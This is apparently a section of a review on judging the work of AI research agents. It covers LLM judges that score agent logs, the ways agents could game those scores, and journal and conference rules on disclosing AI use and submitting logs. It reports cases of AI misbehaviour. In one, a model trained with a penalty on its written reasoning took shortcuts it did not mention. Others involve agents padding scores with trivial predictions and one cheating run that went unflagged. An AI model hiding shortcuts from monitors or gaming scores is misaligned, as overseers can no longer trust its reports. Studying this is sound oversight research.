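*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reports such a test. The agents had to write a software test that exposes a known bug. A developer can see at once whether the new test fails on the faulty code, as it should. But it can fail for an irrelevant reason, so the researchers added checks hidden from both the agent and the judge. The test had to pass once the real fix was in place, pass again on a second try, and still fail after an unrelated change. Of 1,255 attempts,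 722 produced a test that failed on the faulty code, and only 208 of those passed the hidden checks.

Five judges rated the logs for qualities such as how specific the test was to the bug. The added value of a rating S is

Δ = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C)

where E is the hidden result, T the visible one, C the cost, and m measures how well the information after the bar predicts E. Here m is AUROC, for which guessing gives 50 percent. The visible result and the cost alone gave 82.6 percent.

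| Judge | AUROC of its rating alone | Points added to result and cost (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 64.2% | 1.4 (−1.1 to 5.0) |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 67.6% | 2.0 (−1.4 to 6.0) |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 66.5% | 2.3 (−0.6 to 6.5) |
| Qwen3, 14 billion, reasoning first | 70.0% | 1.8 (−1.2 to 5.7) |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 72.8% | 5.0 (1.3 to 9.5) |

All five judges did better than guessing, but only the largest added anything detectable to what a developer already knew. The four smaller ones may still add a little, since their intervals reach up to 6.5 points. Google's Gemma models showed a similar pattern, with the 27-billion-parameter version adding 4.9 points and the smaller ones at most 0.3.

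Yan and colleagues added eight simple counts, such as the number of searches and test runs, to the prediction. The counts raised the AUROC without the largest judge only from 82.6 to 82.7 percent and lowered the AUROC with it from 87.6 to 84.7 percent, probably because the extra inputs led to overfitting. The judge's contribution therefore fell from 5.0 to 2.0 points. Yan and colleagues conclude that counting can replace most of what the judge adds, but the counts recovered almost none of it.

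A judge appears to perform much better when it knows the visible result. When the researchers told the largest judge whether the test had failed on the faulty code, the AUROC of its rating alone rose from 72.8 to 83.1 percent, but part of that rating then repeated the result. EarthVerse's judge knows both the agent's answer and the correct one, so its process scores cannot show how much the log adds.

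The practical gain in this study was modest. If a developer rejected the worse half of the attempts, using the rating along with the result and cost would keep about eight more of the 208 good tests than using the result and cost alone. The rating helped most where the visible result was least informative, adding 11.0 points for the weakest of three agents but only 1.2 for the strongest. That is encouraging for science, where readers can learn little about the procedure from a believable figure such as 74 percent accuracy. But the study covers software tests by small models, and 91 percent of the good tests came from two projects. A similar study of data analysis could use replication as the hidden result, for example by checking whether the hospital's model still beats the checklist on next year's patients.

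### When the score becomes a target

A developer who trusts a process score may want to train agents to raise it, but the agents may learn to leave shortcuts out of their reasoning while still taking them. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

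If a process score relies on an agent's explanations, training could teach the agent to write more convincing ones without working any better. The largest judge in the study by Yan and colleagues may have relied mainly on such explanations. It did about as well when the researchers removed every tool output and left only the agent's own account, with an AUROC of 71.8 percent instead of 72.8.

Actions are harder to fake than written claims because a command returns output that the agent did not write. To earn credit for testing its model on new patients, the hospital's agent has to run the test, and the log then contains the real score even if it is disappointing.

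Shi and colleagues list five ways an agent could write to raise its score. It could state many trivial hypotheses, present tool output as its own insight, cite its earlier thoughts as evidence, admit errors without fixing them, or avoid predictions that might fail. Their main defense is to give credit only for statements linked to an action. They also count every experiment, so an agent that makes no predictions still loses points. The agents in the shadow evaluations did something similar to the fourth when they answered criticism with caveats and left their experiments unchanged.

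An agent can also game a score based on actions by choosing cheap ones. Suppose the agent with the experiment score of 0.52 adds 100 trivial predictions, such as that one more setting will give an accuracy between 50 and 90 percent, and tests each with a quick experiment. If the judge accepts them all as separate, the score becomes

(133/159 + 130/162) / 2 = 0.82

although the agent has learned nothing useful. GroundEval has a similar weakness, because an agent could open every required file and ignore the contents. Both methods also miss anything that happens outside the log, like the script in the one cheating run that Open-Endedness Bench failed to flag.

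Nobody knows yet how far training could raise these scores. Shi and colleagues studied agents that had never encountered their score, which they consider too expensive to use as a training reward. A developer who does train on a process score will need a different score for audits, just as a model tuned on a validation set needs a separate test set. The audit score will help only if the tricks that raise the training score do not also raise the audit score.

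## What do journals and conferences require?

An outside checker can rerun an analysis or trace a number only if the authors release the code, data and log. In late 2026, the newest publication rules mostly require authors to state how they used AI, which is easier than releasing those materials.

### Statements about AI use

The machine learning conference ICLR has one of the most detailed rules. Its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper for the 2027 meeting to include a section on AI use. Authors must disclose whether a language model proposed hypotheses, designed experiments, implemented methods, cleaned the data or interpreted the results. ICLR only recommends disclosure for other tasks, including writing code, though this is hard to separate from implementing methods. Neither list mentions choosing which results to report. The hospital could therefore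 truthfully write that an agent cleaned the data, built the model and interpreted the result, and that two people tested its code, without mentioning the other thirty-nine models.

NeurIPS (2026), another large machine learning conference, requires less. Authors must describe their use of agents only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method, and they can leave out basic help with code. An agent that runs a whole analysis probably counts as non-standard today, but the rule will cover fewer uses as such agents become common. Both conferences require each paper to have a human author who is responsible for it. For position papers, which argue for a view, NeurIPS also required people to write most of the text.

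Journals have similar rules. *Nature* announced in January 2023 that authors must document their use of language models. Since November 2023, *Science* has asked for the full prompt and the version of the tool, but the prompt is only the first part of an agent's log. A biology journal quoted in *Quotes from a Survey on Creativity, Writing, and Reading* can request both prompts and outputs, and may reject or retract a paper if the authors cannot supply the outputs.

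Disclosure statements depend on honest authors. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing 42 papers for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference that required authors to disclose AI use. At least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. One got good scores from experts who had read only its polished opening pages, although the later proofs had no substance. Another had authors who admitted that they had never read it. Kretschmer found the rule too vague to be useful and saw few violators punished, but still wants detailed disclosure to be mandatory. One reviewer's papers cannot show how common the problem is across the conference.

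Some venues are meant for papers by agents. Agents4Science 2025, an online conference organized by researchers at Stanford, required the main author to be an AI system and used AI reviewers as well as human experts. The human authors used a checklist to rate how much of the hypothesis, experiments, analysis and writing came from AI, and they described the AI's limitations. These disclosures show how much of the work AI did, but not how many analyses the agent tried.

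Ordinary venues have also accepted papers written by AI agents. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, notes that ICLR and ACL, a conference on language technology, had already accepted fully AI-generated papers. According to Undark, one AI conference accepted three of four papers by Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, and the reviewers did not know an AI had written them.

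### Code that reviewers need not open

ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML all encourage authors to submit code and let them add data, but their author instructions don't require the full log or the number of attempts. ICML considers whether code is available when deciding on a paper. ICLR recommends including a paragraph on reproducibility. Reviewers at all three may ignore the supplementary files. In the code audit described earlier, few NeurIPS papers had code for every result that the auditing agent traced.

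NeurIPS also makes authors complete a *Paper Checklist*, which requires the main claims to match the results, including how far the results are likely to generalize. In the 2025 version, authors also had to state whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments, for instance on failed runs. This is the closest requirement to a count of attempts, but one long failed run can use as much computing power as a thousand short ones.

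The Transparency and Openness Promotion (TOP) guidelines, from the Center for Open Science, are standards that journals can adopt. The 2025 version covers seven practices, including registering the study and sharing the analysis plan, data and code. A journal picks one of three levels for each practice. At the lowest level, authors only state whether they shared the item. At the middle level they must share it, and at the highest someone independent certifies that they did so properly. TOP also describes having an independent person check whether the reported results can be reproduced from the data and code, and whether the authors reported results selectively. These two checks come closer to checking the procedure than any AI-use statement does, but a journal has to choose them and find someone to do the work.

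### Limits on preprints

The rules of preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, mainly target careless text and the volume of submissions. On arXiv, the main server for physics, mathematics and computer science, authors risk a one-year suspension if they post unchecked AI output. CERN Courier (2026) reports that a suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as citations to papers that do not exist. Tay also lists placeholder data that the authors never replaced with real results. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. The rule also covers only mistakes that are visible in the text, so it would not catch a validation score presented as a test score.

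The biology and medicine preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv require every author to be a verifiable person affiliated with an organization that can handle misconduct allegations. openRxiv's *How we're approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026) states that authors must contribute to the interpretation and must review whatever AI produced. Staff may decline a paper with many invented references or an entirely AI-generated discussion.

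*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. Since October, arXiv has limited authors to two submissions a month and three papers under consideration at once, and rejected papers count toward the limit. Avasthi (2026) objects that volunteer moderators' time now determines how much science enters the record. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. It reduces the number of papers moderators handle without giving them more evidence about each one.

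### Which rule would expose which fault

| Fault | Closest existing rule | Who would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Submission of code and data | A reviewer who reads the code and knows when each value was recorded |
| Best-of-many reporting | None that counts attempts, though the NeurIPS question on total computing gives a hint | Someone with the logs of all runs |
| Steered statistics | A plan registered in advance, plus the TOP check for selective reporting | An independent person who compares the plan with the paper |
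| Bad data preparation | Release of the raw data and the preparation code | A specialist who knows what the columns mean |
| Misattributed numbers | The TOP check that results can be reproduced | Someone who reruns the code and compares each number with its description |

An AI-use statement would not expose any of these faults by itself. An editor can use it to decide which papers to check more closely, but only if the authors filled it in honestly, and careless authors are the least likely to do so.

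### Should authors have to hand over the log?

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of the researchers who tested the two 2025 systems, told Undark that journals and conferences should audit the logs and code of AI research. In Shah's experiment, a judge was much more accurate when given the logs and code. Logs may be the only way to detect that an author ran an experiment many times and reported only the best result, because the author can delete the other runs from the code and the results folder.

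Size is a weak reason not to submit logs. Ten million words of plain text take up about 60 megabytes, which is within NeurIPS's 100-megabyte limit for supplementary files. Trained models and raw simulation output can be far larger, but authors can keep those files themselves and submit only checksums, which would reveal any later change.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. A log may contain unpublished ideas, passwords or a company's code. It also tends to contain user names and folder names, and ICLR rejects any paper whose supplementary files reveal its authors. Software can remove most names, but one missed folder name could get a paper rejected. NeurIPS forbids reviewers to give submitted code to a language model that the conference has not approved, so a reviewer could not use just any chatbot to search the log. The conference would have to provide an approved model, or an outside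 archive could hold the log and open it to auditors after the decision.

At a hospital, the agent's log may be as sensitive as the data. If the agent prints ten rows of a patient table to inspect them, the log contains ten patients' records. An auditor could read the log inside the hospital, under the same rules as anyone else using the data, and publish only the findings. The preprint servers' requirement that authors belong to an accountable organization would help, because that organization could be made responsible for keeping the log. But the hospital would not be independent if it also wanted the study to succeed.

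Reviewers have little time even to read the code, so requiring them to read every log would fail. A conference could instead audit a random sample of papers. If it audited one paper in twenty and the auditors found 78 percent of faults, it would catch about 4 percent of faulty papers. This would deter authors only if the penalty were severe. Conferences can impose severe penalties. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2 percent of all submissions, because 398 reviewers linked to them had broken rules they had agreed to on AI use in reviewing.

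Random audits would also show how common a given fault is in papers by agents, which nobody has measured yet. Auditing 200 randomly chosen papers would estimate the share with that fault to within about 7 percentage points, provided the auditors were accurate. At five hours per paper, this would take 1,000 hours, which a large conference could pay for more easily than it could get thousands of volunteers to read logs.

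The most serious objection to mandatory logs is that authors can edit them before submission. An outside archive that receives each entry as the agent writes it would prevent later changes. But a researcher could run the agent nine times on a private computer and send only a tenth run to the archive. Registering the project before the first run would make this harder but not impossible. The company that provides the model could record all runs on an account, but researchers can open a second account or use an open-weight model on their own machines. Mandatory logs would therefore work best against carelessness and ordinary selective reporting, and much less well against planned fraud.

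Even an accurate log helps only if readers know where to look. Kuznetsov and colleagues argue that an agent must declare when it replaces a dataset with one that is not equivalent, so that nobody has to discover the change in the log afterward. A journal could require a one-page list of substitutions, dropped runs and departures from the plan, each with a link to the log entry. Reviewers would read the page, and auditors would check a sample of the links.

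### What agents read

Publication rules also affect future agents, because agents search the published literature for ideas and evidence. Researchers publish positive results more readily than null results, in which a study finds no effect. Chauhan (2026) argues in *Dead Science Walking* that agents will therefore revive refuted claims and then cite one another's papers as if they were independent confirmation.

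Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the idea in psychology that self-control draws on a limited supply. Many early studies supported it, but a large preregistered replication in 2016 found little sign of the effect. An agent that retrieves only the early studies could, without fabricating anything, propose a new program based on ego depletion, and an AI reviewer could approve it because it cites so many papers. This is a thought experiment, and Chauhan did not test whether an agent would make this mistake.

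To measure the bias in the literature, Chauhan defines the null result gap:

Δ = (share of published hypotheses presented as successful) − (share that are true or replicate)

In psychology, about 92 percent of published hypotheses are reported as successful, but only 36 percent of 100 studies replicated in a well-known project, which gives a gap of Δ = 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. Δ is estimated at roughly 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Chauhan chose these fields because their replication problems are well documented, so they do not represent science as a whole. A failed replication also does not prove that the original claim was false.

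Chauhan then estimates how much an agent could add to the bias, assuming that searching the literature multiplies it by 1.4, writing by 1.3 and automated review by 1.2. Together they multiply it by about 2.18. These multipliers are loosely based on studies of related biases, one of which found that language models overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of their summaries of scientific work. The product cannot measure growth in the gap itself, because even if an agent presented every claim as successful and all of them were false, Δ would be 1, only 1.8 times the figure for psychology. Chauhan calls the product an index, not a probability, and relies mainly on the qualitative claim that the biases push in the same direction.

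Chauhan has better evidence for individual steps in the argument. In a 2025 study Chauhan cites, ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the problems. In another, three chatbots used 84 of 93 retracted articles on stem cells in their answers. Both studies tested older models, and a newer agent that looks up each paper's status might do better. Chauhan also cites a count by GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection software, of 100 invented citations in 51 papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2025. This shows that false references get through peer review, but inventing a citation is a different fault from one agent mistaking another agent's real paper for independent support. Chauhan acknowledges having no direct evidence for that last step, only a structural argument.

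Chauhan proposes databases of null results that agents can search, tests that penalize agents for relying on retracted papers, and a "corpus card" on which authors state what literature their system could read. The card would also list the share of null results and whether the system could retrieve other agents' reports. Like an AI-use statement, it would describe the inputs but not what the agent did with them.

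Publishing more null results is the most direct remedy, and NeurIPS now has a category for papers about negative results, though it expects the bar to be high. The limit on arXiv may have the opposite effect, because a laboratory whose agents finish ten studies a month can post only two under each author's name and will probably choose the positive ones. A database that accepted every null result from an agent would need the data and sample size behind each verdict, because the 936 agents that reviewed each other's work often overinterpreted their null results.
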